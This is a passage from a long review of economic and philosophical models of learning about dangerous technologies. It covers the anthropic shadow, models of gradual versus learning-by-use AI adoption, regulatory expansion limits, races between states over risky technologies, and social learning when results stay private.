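Pitsuwan assumes that λ is greater than *s*, which guarantees that one accident ends all use of a technology whose hazard was unknown. If the hazard of a dangerous technology were only 0.08, the young would gain 0.02 on average by using it even when they knew it was dangerous, while the two living generations together would lose 0.06. The young would therefore keep using it after every catastrophe. The assumption excludes this case, in which the conflict between users and bystanders is at its worst and learning would not resolve it.

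This assumption is less restrictive than it may seem, because *s* measures the benefit relative to the damage. For a global catastrophe, *s* could be far smaller than 0.1, and then even a small hazard would be greater than *s*. Pitsuwan shows that risk aversion lowers the effective value of *s* and raises the effective discount factor, but leaves the structure of the results unchanged. With a common form of risk aversion (exponential utility with a coefficient of 1), the myopic cutoff in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.31.

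The model also assumes that society can learn about a technology only by using it. Pitsuwan suggests that, for artificial intelligence, the safe option could mean not advancing its capabilities until society learns more about the dangers. But in his model a society that abstains learns nothing, and so abstains forever. Research that could reveal a danger without exposing everyone to it would give the generations a third option. It would be especially valuable where their beliefs would otherwise lead them to avoid a technology that is in fact safe.

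He does consider a society with a rare chance to change its initial belief. Because that belief determines whether the technology is used forever or never, he links the idea to the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that we live during "the hinge of history". Better evidence at the start could matter for every later generation, but the stakes look higher in the model than they are because it allows no later change of mind except after an accident.

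Finally, everyone in the model agrees about the danger, and only one generation can act at a time. If several users could act at once and disagreed, the most optimistic might go ahead against the wishes of the rest. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race between two developers who each believe their own technology is safer than their rival's. A larger potential catastrophe then gives each developer a stronger reason to go first, because each thinks it is protecting the world from the other.

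## Whether survival is evidence when failure would leave no observers

In Pitsuwan's model, every catastrophe leaves some survivors. If an accident would instead leave none, anyone who looks back on a series of trials will find that no trial caused an accident, whether the technology was safe or dangerous.

The bandit models treat survival like any other uneventful result. If a dangerous technology has a 20% chance of killing everyone in each trial, surviving ten trials lowers the probability that the technology is dangerous from 0.3 to 0.044. One could object that survivors could not have observed any other outcome, so their survival is not evidence and the probability should stay at 0.3. The next trial would then have a 6% chance of killing everyone, instead of 0.9%.

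### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that a record of survival makes catastrophes look rarer than they are, because nobody can find in their own past an event that would have left no observers. The "shadow" in the title refers to these missing events.

Their simplest model has an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given period and a 10% chance that humanity would survive one. Out of 1,000 such histories, 500 have no eruption, 50 have an eruption that people survive, and 450 end in extinction. People remain in 550 histories, and 50 of those, or 1 in 11, include an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times what survivors' records suggest. If *P* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the ratio of the true chance to the apparent one is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*.

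As *Q* approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone. They apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared might set off a change in the vacuum that would destroy the planet. In 1983 the physicists Hut and Rees had argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had hit the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without causing such a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed the disaster, so its absence from the Earth and Moon's history is no reassurance about colliders.

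In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) thinks that accounting for the anthropic shadow shortens estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could trigger it.

### The prisoner and the Martian

The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner facing a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner was very unlikely to survive if they meant to kill him, so he has good reason to suspect that they didn't, even though he could not have observed anything if they had killed him. Elliott Sober, in his early discussions of the example, held that a bystander could draw this conclusion but the prisoner could not, because the prisoner was bound to observe his own survival if he observed anything.

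In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong asks whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five of the seven people he asked said it wasn't. He thinks they confused the probability of survival with the probability of danger. Given that people are alive to discuss the Cold War, the probability that they survived it is 1, however dangerous it was. But survival was less likely if the danger was high, so learning that people survived makes high danger less probable.

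*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) extends the bystander's case to a whole planet. Suppose a Martian called Jill, whose own planet is in no danger, watches Earth survive ten trials. She could have seen Earth destroyed, so her probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 0.3 to 0.044. Jack, on Earth, knows everything about the trials that she does. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on whether the technology is dangerous. If Jack stays at 0.3, he disagrees with her despite having the same evidence.

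Selection sometimes destroys evidence. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little evidence that the diet is healthy, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. But if he had chosen ten young people who ate the diet and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. Thomas argues that Jack is not in the position of the researcher who sought out survivors.

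He also explains why 5.5 should not be used as a correction. If the chance of an eruption is 1/2, survivors should expect to find eruptions in about 1 period in 11. But it does not follow that survivors who find this frequency should believe the chance is 1/2.

Suppose they find one eruption in eleven periods, and the chance of an eruption in each period can only be 1/2 or 1/11. Surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. Together, these comparisons favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. The correction uses only the second comparison, and Thomas calls leaving out the first a form of base-rate neglect.

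A more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* seems to support him. Ćirković and colleagues let both the chance of a disaster and its deadliness vary, and calculate the probability that an observer exists and sees a given number of disasters. If every value for the chance of a disaster is equally likely at the start, their formula lowers the average estimate of that chance from 1/2 to 1/12 after ten periods with no disaster, even if every disaster would be fatal.

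Someone can accept survival as evidence of safety without being very confident that an activity is safe. Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, gives the example of a person who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident. His survival is some evidence that the hobby is safe, but far too little to outweigh the strong reasons for thinking it dangerous.

### Which principle gives which number

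Two principles for reasoning from one's own existence dominate this debate. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers who actually exist, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply.

Suppose that, if the world survives the ten trials, as many people live after them as before. The table gives the belief of someone who lives after the trials. In the last column, very many inhabited worlds all run the same trials, and the technology is either dangerous in all of them or safe in all of them.

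| Principle | Reference class | One inhabited world | Very many worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | Everyone, or survivors only | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Self-sampling | Everyone before and after the trials | 0.044 | 0.077 |
| Self-sampling | Survivors only | 0.044 | 0.300 |

With one world, both principles agree with ordinary conditioning. A dangerous technology would probably have left no survivors, so the existence of at least one is evidence that the technology is safe. With many worlds, some people survive even if the technology is dangerous. If the reference class contains only survivors, all its members see a clean record whether or not the technology is dangerous, so the record is uninformative.

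That choice of class is hard to defend for trials within a lifetime, since it leaves out everyone who lived before the trials, including the survivors at an earlier age. If the class includes these earlier people, the belief falls to 0.077, because about half of all people live after the trials if the technology is safe, but only about a tenth do if it is dangerous.

Another argument also leads to 0.3 if the universe is large enough. Armstrong's post proposes updating only on the fact that someone exactly like you exists. In a vast universe, such a person almost certainly exists somewhere even if most worlds destroy themselves, so the fact provides almost no information. Armstrong later marked this part of the post as obsolete.

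With one world, the belief stays at 0.3 only if one takes it as given that somebody survived, rather than counting it as evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall did something similar in a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is about a million times as likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million as it is if the risk is 7 in 100,000. But if observers need 200,000 years to emerge, and one takes their emergence as given, survival for that long no longer favors the lower risk. Thomas replies that the emergence of observers is itself evidence that the risk was low.

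The self-sampling assumption can also make people more pessimistic. Suppose there is one world, and eight times as many people will live after the present survivors if the technology is safe, but nobody will if it is dangerous. If the reference class includes these future people, a random member is more likely to be alive now if the technology is dangerous. After ten trials, the belief that the technology is dangerous is then 0.19. This is a version of the Doomsday Argument, which infers from our place in history that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. The self-indication assumption cancels this effect and gives 0.044 again.

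In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) rejects the Doomsday Argument on a simpler principle, that people should usually match their beliefs to the chances they know. If a dangerous technology has a 0.107 chance of passing ten trials, the update should use that number, which gives 0.044. In the later paper he adds that ordinary reasoning about coin flips should not depend on how many people will exist as a result. This seems the best reason for keeping the bandit models' update, though not everyone working on these problems accepts it.

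### Accidents that leave witnesses

The disagreement matters much less if some accidents would have left survivors to report them. Suppose a dangerous technology still fails in a fifth of trials, but only some of its failures kill everyone. The next table gives the belief after ten trials without a failure of any kind.

| Share of failures that would leave witnesses | Ordinary conditioning | Survival counts for nothing |
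|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.300 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| 50% | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| 90% | 0.044 | 0.053 |
| All | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Someone who doesn't count survival as evidence can still learn from the absence of smaller accidents, because survivors could have seen those. For vaccines, aircraft batteries and most other technologies in the earlier models, nearly all failures leave witnesses, so counting survival as evidence leads to the same conclusions as ignoring it.

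Evidence other than our own survival also helps. Ćirković and colleagues say that the anthropic shadow hardly affects estimates of the risk from a passing black hole, because these rely on what astronomers know about the surrounding stars. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) use the Earth's age to estimate how often cosmic catastrophes occur. If they were frequent, observers would tend to live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Tegmark and Bostrom infer that the typical time between catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculates that counting survival directly would raise this to about 4.5 billion, so whether survival counts as evidence changes the answer here by less than a factor of two.

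Near misses are harder to interpret, because surviving a disaster suggests both that disasters are common and that they are not always fatal. In the four-period version of Ćirković and colleagues' general model, the estimated chance of a fatal disaster in the next period is 8.3% if there have been no disasters, 12.5% after two survivable ones and 13.9% after four. Near misses are therefore a reason for more worry in this model, even though each one lowers the estimated chance that the next disaster would be fatal if it happened.

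The post *nuclear war anthropics* quotes a conversation between Julia Galef and Toby Ord about the Cold War. Galef would have given many of the near misses a 25% chance of leading to nuclear war, but she came to doubt these estimates because together they make the absence of war look surprising. With ten such episodes, the chance of avoiding war would be about 6%. If each episode had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war would be 60%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should give the 25% figure a probability of only 9% after ten near misses without a war.

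If war would have killed everyone, and survival in that case is not evidence, the weight on the higher figure stays at 50%. But *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a post about nuclear deterrence, points out that a war would have left many survivors. How much the selection effect distorts the evidence then depends on how large today's population would be if there had been a war, relative to its actual size. If it would be a tenth as large, and we treat ourselves as people chosen at random from many such worlds, the weight on the higher figure falls to 29%.

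### Free-riding without evidence

Suppose a failed trial would kill everyone, and each party's loss would be 50 times its benefit from running one trial. A party that weighs each trial separately then has a cutoff of 0.1. At a belief of 0.3 it abstains. If its neighbours run trials anyway, ordinary conditioning brings its belief below 0.1 after seven of them. It can therefore still use its neighbours' results, although waiting no longer protects it from their accidents.

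If survival carries no information, the party's belief stays at 0.3 and it never joins, however long its neighbours have experimented and survived. Their trials expose it to danger, but it learns nothing from them. Free-riding on information disappears because there is no information to use. The encouragement effect also disappears, since a party cannot reassure others by surviving.

The forum post *anthropically blind* criticizes the anthropic shadow as reflectively inconsistent, meaning that people who accept it would reject plans they had made beforehand. Before the trials, the party in this example would plan to join if it survived seven of them, because the technology is safe in 92% of the cases in which it does. If it then survived all seven but refused to count that as evidence, it would abandon the plan.

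Each trial endangers the other parties whether or not survival is evidence. With ten parties, a planner would weigh one party's benefit from a trial against the losses of all ten, so her cutoff for a single trial would be 0.01. At a belief of 0.05, each party would use the technology and the planner would forbid it. With ordinary conditioning, eight survived trials would bring the belief below her cutoff too. If survival carries no information, the belief would stay at 0.05, and the planner and the parties would disagree for as long as the parties survived.

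Even with ordinary conditioning, only the good results of such trials are useful. In *Breakdowns*, the planner would start experimenting at more pessimistic beliefs in a larger group because one party's accident warned all the others. An accident that kills everyone leaves no one to warn, so a larger group only adds to the losses.

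## 2022 to 2026: models of AI adoption and technology races

Two models of AI adoption give opposite advice, largely because they make different assumptions about whether society can learn how dangerous a technology is without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, and conclude that it should adopt AI gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society discovers harms only through use, and finds that faster adoption can then be better.

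### Learning by waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. But the new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, an outcome they call a disaster. A sector that is using the technology when a disaster strikes may be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove AI chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

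Let *p* be the probability that a disaster is on its way. If it is, it arrives at rate λ, so *p* falls at speed λp(1 − p) as long as nothing happens. This is Keller and Rady's formula without the factor K, which is the total use by all parties. Learning therefore does not depend on use, as in Gerlagh and Liski's climate model.

Suppose a sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and Q_N with the new one. These amounts grow at rates g_O and g_N, and the discount rate is ρ. After a disaster, the new technology does harm worth *d* times its output each year, and η is the probability that a sector using it cannot switch back. If *d* is at least 1, a planner should switch the sector to the new technology when

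Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output today. On the right, pλη is the chance per year that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket is the loss from being trapped, which consists of the old technology's forgone output and the net harm from the new one, both permanent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The initial belief that a disaster will happen is 0.2, about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to switch back. The harm *d* ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors, and the two technologies start out equally productive.

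If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and 30 years pass without a disaster, it produces 1.20 for every unit the old one produces. The belief has fallen to 0.053, and the chance of being trapped in a given year is 0.13%. For a sector with *d* = 2, the loss from being trapped would be about 136, so the expected loss is 0.18 a year. This is less than the gain of 0.20, so the sector should switch. A sector with *d* = 3 should wait, because its expected loss is 0.29.

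The next table gives the share of sectors that use the new technology if no disaster occurs. The columns for firms use another of the paper's examples, in which a firm bears only the square root of the social harm, so it counts a harm of 4 as 2.

| Years without a disaster | Belief | Planner, 2.6% growth | Firms, 2.6% growth | Planner, 3.8% growth | Firms, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.084 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
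| 30 | 0.053 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 0.033 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.020 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| 60 | 0.012 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The planner is cautious only because switching may be irreversible. If η were zero, the right side of the rule would be zero, and every sector would switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. The harm starts only when the disaster does, so a sector that can switch back at that point suffers none of it.

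Surprisingly, the planner takes longer to finish adopting a technology that grows faster. The technology's harm grows with its capabilities, so being stuck with a fast-growing one is worse. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that this result depends on harm growing with capability. If the harm stays constant, faster growth speeds up adoption.

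In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a new technology too fast because they ignore part of the harm it does to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, so a sector where the technology does great social harm could be among the first to adopt it. A uniform tax across sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm may help.

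None of this is free-riding, because no firm is waiting for another's results.

Acemoglu and Lensman say they separate learning from use mostly for simplicity, and that people can recognize many misuses of a technology before it is used everywhere. But in the example with 2.6% growth, the planner leaves the technology unused for the first 18 years, while the belief falls from 0.20 to 0.09. If only use could reveal the danger, the belief would still be 0.20. Under the same rule, the first sectors would then switch after about 37 years, though the planner would have a new reason to switch some of them sooner, to learn whether the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments to future work, and the extensions in the online appendix use the same learning process.

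### Learning by use

The two-period example from the beginning shows how much depends on this assumption. In that example, using the technology yields a gain of 1 per period, a dangerous technology also causes a loss of 4, and the technology is dangerous with probability 0.3.

| | Use in period 1 | Wait in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone reveals the danger | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Only use reveals the danger | 0.5 | 0 |

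Gans distinguishes lab learning from learning by doing. With lab learning, a laboratory will settle the question by period 2 whatever anyone does, so waiting avoids the expected loss of 0.2 in period 1 and gives up nothing. With learning by doing, only use can settle the question, so someone who waits learns nothing and abstains again in period 2.

His model has the same structure, but with a single planner who can also use the technology on a partial scale. If she uses it at a fraction *x* of full scale in period 1 and it is dangerous, the harm is discovered with probability *x*. If no harm appears, her belief that the technology is dangerous falls as it would after one clean trial with a hazard rate of *x*. For example, if she uses it at half scale and sees no harm, a belief of 0.3 falls to 0.18.

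When the planner can reverse her decision, half-measures are never best. Let *b* be the benefit per period, *d* the loss if the technology is dangerous, and δ the discount factor. If only use reveals the danger, she should use the technology fully when *p* is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

and otherwise not at all. With δ = 1 this is 0.4, the same as the lone party's cutoff in the original example. The next table applies Gans's model to the other cases, assuming that a period in the laboratory settles the question completely. (The formulas for the cutoffs in his January 2024 manuscript contain algebra slips, so these figures come directly from its payoff functions.)

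| | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | Full use below 0.25 | Full use below 0.25 |
| Learning only by use | Full use below 0.40 | Full use below 0.14, partial use up to 0.29 |
| Learning by waiting | Full use below 0.25 | Full use below 0.14 |

If the planner can reverse her decision, learning by use makes her more willing to use the technology. Learning by waiting then has no effect on her first decision, because she can use the technology now and still act on the laboratory's result later.

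If use is irreversible, a decision-maker has reason to be more careful. At a belief of 0.2, full use in period 1 commits her to full use in period 2 and is worth 0.4 in total. If she can learn about the danger in the lab, waiting is worth 0.8. If only use reveals the danger, her best choice is to use the technology at two-thirds of full scale, which is worth 0.47. This gives her most of the information without committing her completely.

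A more pessimistic planner, with a belief of 0.27, would not use the technology at all if she could learn nothing. If she can learn by using it, she should try it at about 45% of full scale, even though she can't undo this. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to delay therefore requires not only irreversibility but also either learning that doesn't depend on use or a planner who is already fairly optimistic.

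The right assumption probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the real world behaves like the test, as with many drugs and building materials. Tests are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as they might with a new social media algorithm that looks harmless until it is in wide use. He is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he says resemble those people feared from earlier information technology.

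The case for learning by use is much weaker when the possible loss is catastrophic. If the loss in the example were 20 instead of 4, using the technology first would be worth 1 − 6 + 0.7 = −4.3, so the information gained would not justify the trial.

Gans also considers spending to limit the damage, for example on better cybersecurity. When harms appear only through use and the planner can reverse her decision, this spending makes learning less valuable because there is less harm left to avoid, so the two policies are substitutes.

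His planner decides for everyone, so the model has no free-riding. Suppose instead that two users decide separately and each bears only its own losses. With lab learning, each would wait at a belief of 0.3 and expect a payoff of 0.7, whatever the other did. If only use reveals the danger, the users again conflict over who goes first, and too few trials take place. Learning by use can therefore justify subsidizing early use as well as allowing it. But if bystanders bear part of the harm, users might go ahead too readily.

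### When learning takes both time and use

Some dangers appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, as with a drug whose side effects take years to develop. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm can learn both by expanding a technology and by waiting. The firm can't reverse an expansion. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but may ignore some of the harm to others or receive an unusually large share of the gains.

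They recommend limiting how far the firm can expand in each period. The regulator works out the path she would follow herself, using only what she knows, and makes that path the maximum, though the firm can always expand more slowly. The limit is adaptive, so it can rise faster after good news and stop rising after bad news.

Suppose full use yields 1 if the technology is safe and costs society a net 3 if it is dangerous, with the firm bearing half of that loss, or 1.5. If the believed probability of danger is 0.3, society expects to lose 0.2 from full use but the firm expects to gain 0.25, so the firm wants to expand and the limit prevents it. If the firm privately learns something that raises its belief to 0.5, it expects to lose 0.25 from full use and restricts its use voluntarily. At that belief, society's expected loss from full use would be 1. Whenever the firm is more cautious than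 the limit requires, society benefits too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, even if the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. They also show that, if the number of possible scales is finite, it is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to abandon. Martimort and Guillouet's cap, by contrast, works because nobody can change it for a fixed period.

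The regulator still has to know how much the technology could benefit or harm society and be able to enforce the limit. Because the model has only one firm, it shows how a regulator could restrain a firm that is too eager, but not what to do if several firms each wait for another to go first.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a company considering AI for its own business. Waiting only lets the company decide later, while a small pilot also helps it learn whether AI will be profitable, though not whether it will do harm.

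### When being first pays

In the two-period example, a party that waits gives up only the chance to use the technology in period 1. In many industries, it would also lose customers to a neighbour that had already started. Suppose that if one party uses the technology alone in period 1, its head start takes 0.5 from the other party if the technology turns out to be safe. At a belief of 0.3, the payoffs are now as follows.

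| | The other party uses first | The other party waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Use in period 1** | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| **Wait in period 1** | 0.35 | 0 |

Each party now does better by using the technology in period 1, whatever the other does. Both therefore use it then and jointly earn 1.0, although one trial would have been enough and would have earned them 1.2. The head start only moves money from one party to the other, so a planner would ignore it. Any head start worth more than about 0.29 leads both parties to use the technology in period 1.

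A reward for going first can correct a shortage of trials or create a surplus, depending on its size. At a belief of 0.45, the original parties ran no trial, although the planner wanted one. With a head start worth 0.5, a party that goes first alone at that belief expects a payoff of 0.025, just enough to make the trial worthwhile. With a head start worth 2, a party would go first alone even at a belief of 0.55, where the trial lowers the pair's combined expected payoff by 0.30.

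Here the trial still provides information, but the head start outweighs the benefit of waiting for that information. The two main models of races between states leave out information from trials.

### The laggard's gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each want to be first to deploy a powerful military technology. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge and has some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. A state at the top level can deploy the technology without risk. Below that level, a deployment may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both states.

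Both states consider a disaster worse than losing. Let a disaster be worth −1, winning 0 and losing −*e*, where *e* measures what Stafford and colleagues call enmity.

As a simplified case, suppose the state that is behind is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of disaster, a 30% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. With payoffs of −1 for disaster, 0 for winning and −*e* for losing, deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6*e* and waiting is worth −*e*, so the state deploys if *e* is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 5%, with the same chance of disaster, *e* would have to be above about 0.67.

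In the full game, a laggard that waits may still catch up, and the leader may change its behaviour in response, but enmity and the quality of the laggard's technology still matter. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of success, the laggard deploys the riskiest version it can build. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally capable version more safely, so a close race is less dangerous than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so the danger increases as the gap closes. If enmity is low enough, both states can wait until one of them has mastered the technology.

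Stafford and colleagues prove this for certain ranges of the other parameters and find similar results numerically for many others. They always consider the equilibrium with the lowest risk of disaster, so the risk among actual rivals might be higher.

They also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of their examples with low enmity, the laggard refrains from deploying if the riskiest version has just over a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is just under 17%, both states always deploy the most capable version they can. A small safety improvement that lowers the chance past this threshold therefore increases the overall danger, though a larger improvement could still reduce it.

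These results do not depend on learning from trials. The states know the risk of each version from the start. Their knowledge grows randomly, at the same rate whether or not anyone deploys the technology, and neither side learns anything from a failed deployment. A state that waits relies on its own researchers, as in a version of lab learning where each state has its own laboratory.

If states could learn from failed deployments, a state would have some reason to let its rival try first. In the simplified case, however, that attempt would give the rival a 30% chance of winning outright and carry a 10% chance of a shared disaster.

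The states' haste also doesn't depend on shared harm, whereas the haste of Pitsuwan's generations did. In one extension, a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. The main results still hold because the states still want to win, even though they no longer need to pre-empt a rival's accident.

### Knowing how close the rival is

In Stafford and colleagues' model, each state can see how advanced the other is. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) compare races in which each state knows no one's capabilities, only its own, or everyone's.

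Each state in this model starts with a capability drawn at random from a range and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety reduces its performance and its chance of winning. The winner deploys the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − η, where η is now the enmity between the states.

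Races also differ in how much luck matters. In a highly decisive race, a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. The formulas are simplest when the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by η. If each state knows only its own capability, its safety is that capability divided by 1 + η. Safety is capped at 1 in both cases.

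Suppose η is 0.9 and the two states' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. If the capabilities are private, the stronger state wins with a safety level of 0.79, so the chance of disaster is 21%. If they are public, both states see how close they are and cut safety to try to win, which raises the chance of disaster to 89%.

Now suppose the capabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. If they are private, the stronger state doesn't know that its rival is far behind, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they are public, the stronger state knows its lead is large enough to let it be careful, and the chance falls to zero.

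Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposing effects, and its average effect depends on how often rivals are close in capability. The table gives the average chance of disaster in the most decisive kind of race, with η still at 0.9 and all capabilities in the range equally likely.

| Range of capabilities | Unknown to everyone | Known only to their owners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
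| 0 to 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

States that don't know even their own strength are the most careful, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this is never more dangerous than when each state knows only its own strength.

In an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, the better performer always won, and public knowledge could be more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity was high. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that private knowledge can be more dangerous than public knowledge when luck matters more. Cutting safety then raises the chance of winning by less, so even close rivals have less reason to do it, and they take no risks if luck matters enough.

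They illustrate these effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. When the United States learned in 1961 that this was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can cause haste. It is weaker evidence for the model's claim about safety, because building missiles quickly is not the same as building them carelessly.

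In one extension of this model, the states free-ride on each other's safety work, not on information. If the loser's work also affects the chance of disaster, as it might when both states test the technology, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. When capabilities are unknown and range from 0 to 1, and the winner and loser contribute equally to safety, the chance of disaster rises from 44% to 69%.

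In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn only about each other's strength. They already know how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, so they can learn nothing about the hazard from a rival's test. In a real race, a public test could reveal both. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, other countries knew that a satellite could reach orbit and that the Soviet Union could put one there. A successful trial of a dangerous technology could likewise reassure rivals about its safety while showing them that they had less time to be careful.

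## 2007 to 2026: results and risk estimates that stay private

Sputnik's success was public, but more often outsiders can see that a party is using a technology and not how well it is going. A hospital may know that its neighbour has bought a surgical robot without knowing how the operations turned out, so it has to guess the results from whether the neighbour keeps using the robot. This is the reverse of the implant example, where accidents were public and use was hidden.

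Most work on this problem concerns good news. Suppose, as before, that a good technology produces a success in a fifth of trials, a bad one never does, and the initial probability that the technology is bad is 0.3. A party that has run ten trials without a success raises that probability to 0.80. Its neighbour has also run ten trials and will give up now unless it has had a success. If the neighbour gives up, the party raises the probability to 0.97. If the neighbour carries on, the technology must be good. But if the neighbour would have carried on in either case, its decision to run another trial reveals nothing and the probability stays at 0.80. A party therefore needs to know others' strategies to interpret their actions, and those strategies depend on how the others interpret its own actions.

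### When quitting is final

Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007), in *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, made the problem manageable by assuming that a party that quits can never come back. This rules out the usual kind of free-riding, in which a party watches from the safe arm and returns later. One example in their 2004 working paper is fishermen who can count the boats still out at night but cannot see what the others have caught.

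In equilibrium, each party forms a private belief from its own results alone and quits when that belief passes a cutoff. The cutoff depends on the date and on whether the other party has quit. With two parties, the longer the other stays, the worse a party's own results have to be before it quits.

A neighbour's departure is usually but not always bad news. A neighbour that quits in the tenth year must have had poor results by then, but its results must also have been good enough to keep it going for nine years. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that if the technology is bad, the parties cannot keep each other going forever, and everyone eventually quits. If it is good, there is some chance that everyone stays, though a party may leave after an unlucky start.

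*On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) keeps the assumption that quitting is final and compares private results with public ones. The table applies its analysis to the earlier breakthrough example, where the safe arm yields 1 a year, a good risky arm yields 2 a year on average and succeeds on average once every five years, and players initially put the probability that the risky arm is bad at 0.3.

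| | Trial-years if the arm is bad | Expected payoff per party, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 9.7 | 1.476 |
| Two parties, results public | 9.7 to 12.3 | 1.523 to 1.530 |
| Two parties, results private | 24.1 on average | 1.476 |

When results are public, the parties only have to coordinate on when to stop, and the best equilibrium is the planner's solution. The parties run about twice as many trials as the planner would when results are private, but each does no better than it would alone.

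In equilibrium, neither party quits in the first 9.7 years, even without a success, so neither learns anything from the other in that time. After that, each chooses its quitting date at random. If neither has had a success, the first one quits after another 2.3 years on average, and the other follows at once because it now knows that both have failed. A party has no reason to wait for the other to quit, since seeing the other quit would only make it more eager to do the same. Each therefore quits at the same belief as a lone party would, and there is no encouragement effect.

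### Waves of exits

*Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2011) studies larger groups, in which quitting is again final. The parties have similar but not identical prospects. For example, most firms' products might sell when demand is high and only a few when it is low, so a firm that knows demand is high still can't be sure its own product will sell. Each firm sees only its own successes.

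Most of the time, few firms leave. A firm without a success grows more pessimistic about its own prospects, but seeing the others stay reassures it, and the two effects balance. When one firm quits, the remaining firms without a success become more pessimistic, and all of them want to quit too.

The firms can't all quit at once in equilibrium, because a firm that waited a moment longer would learn a great deal from seeing how many had stayed. So each quits with some probability. If any do, the rest become more pessimistic and face the same choice again. The wave ends when a round passes with no exits, or when the last firm without a success has gone.

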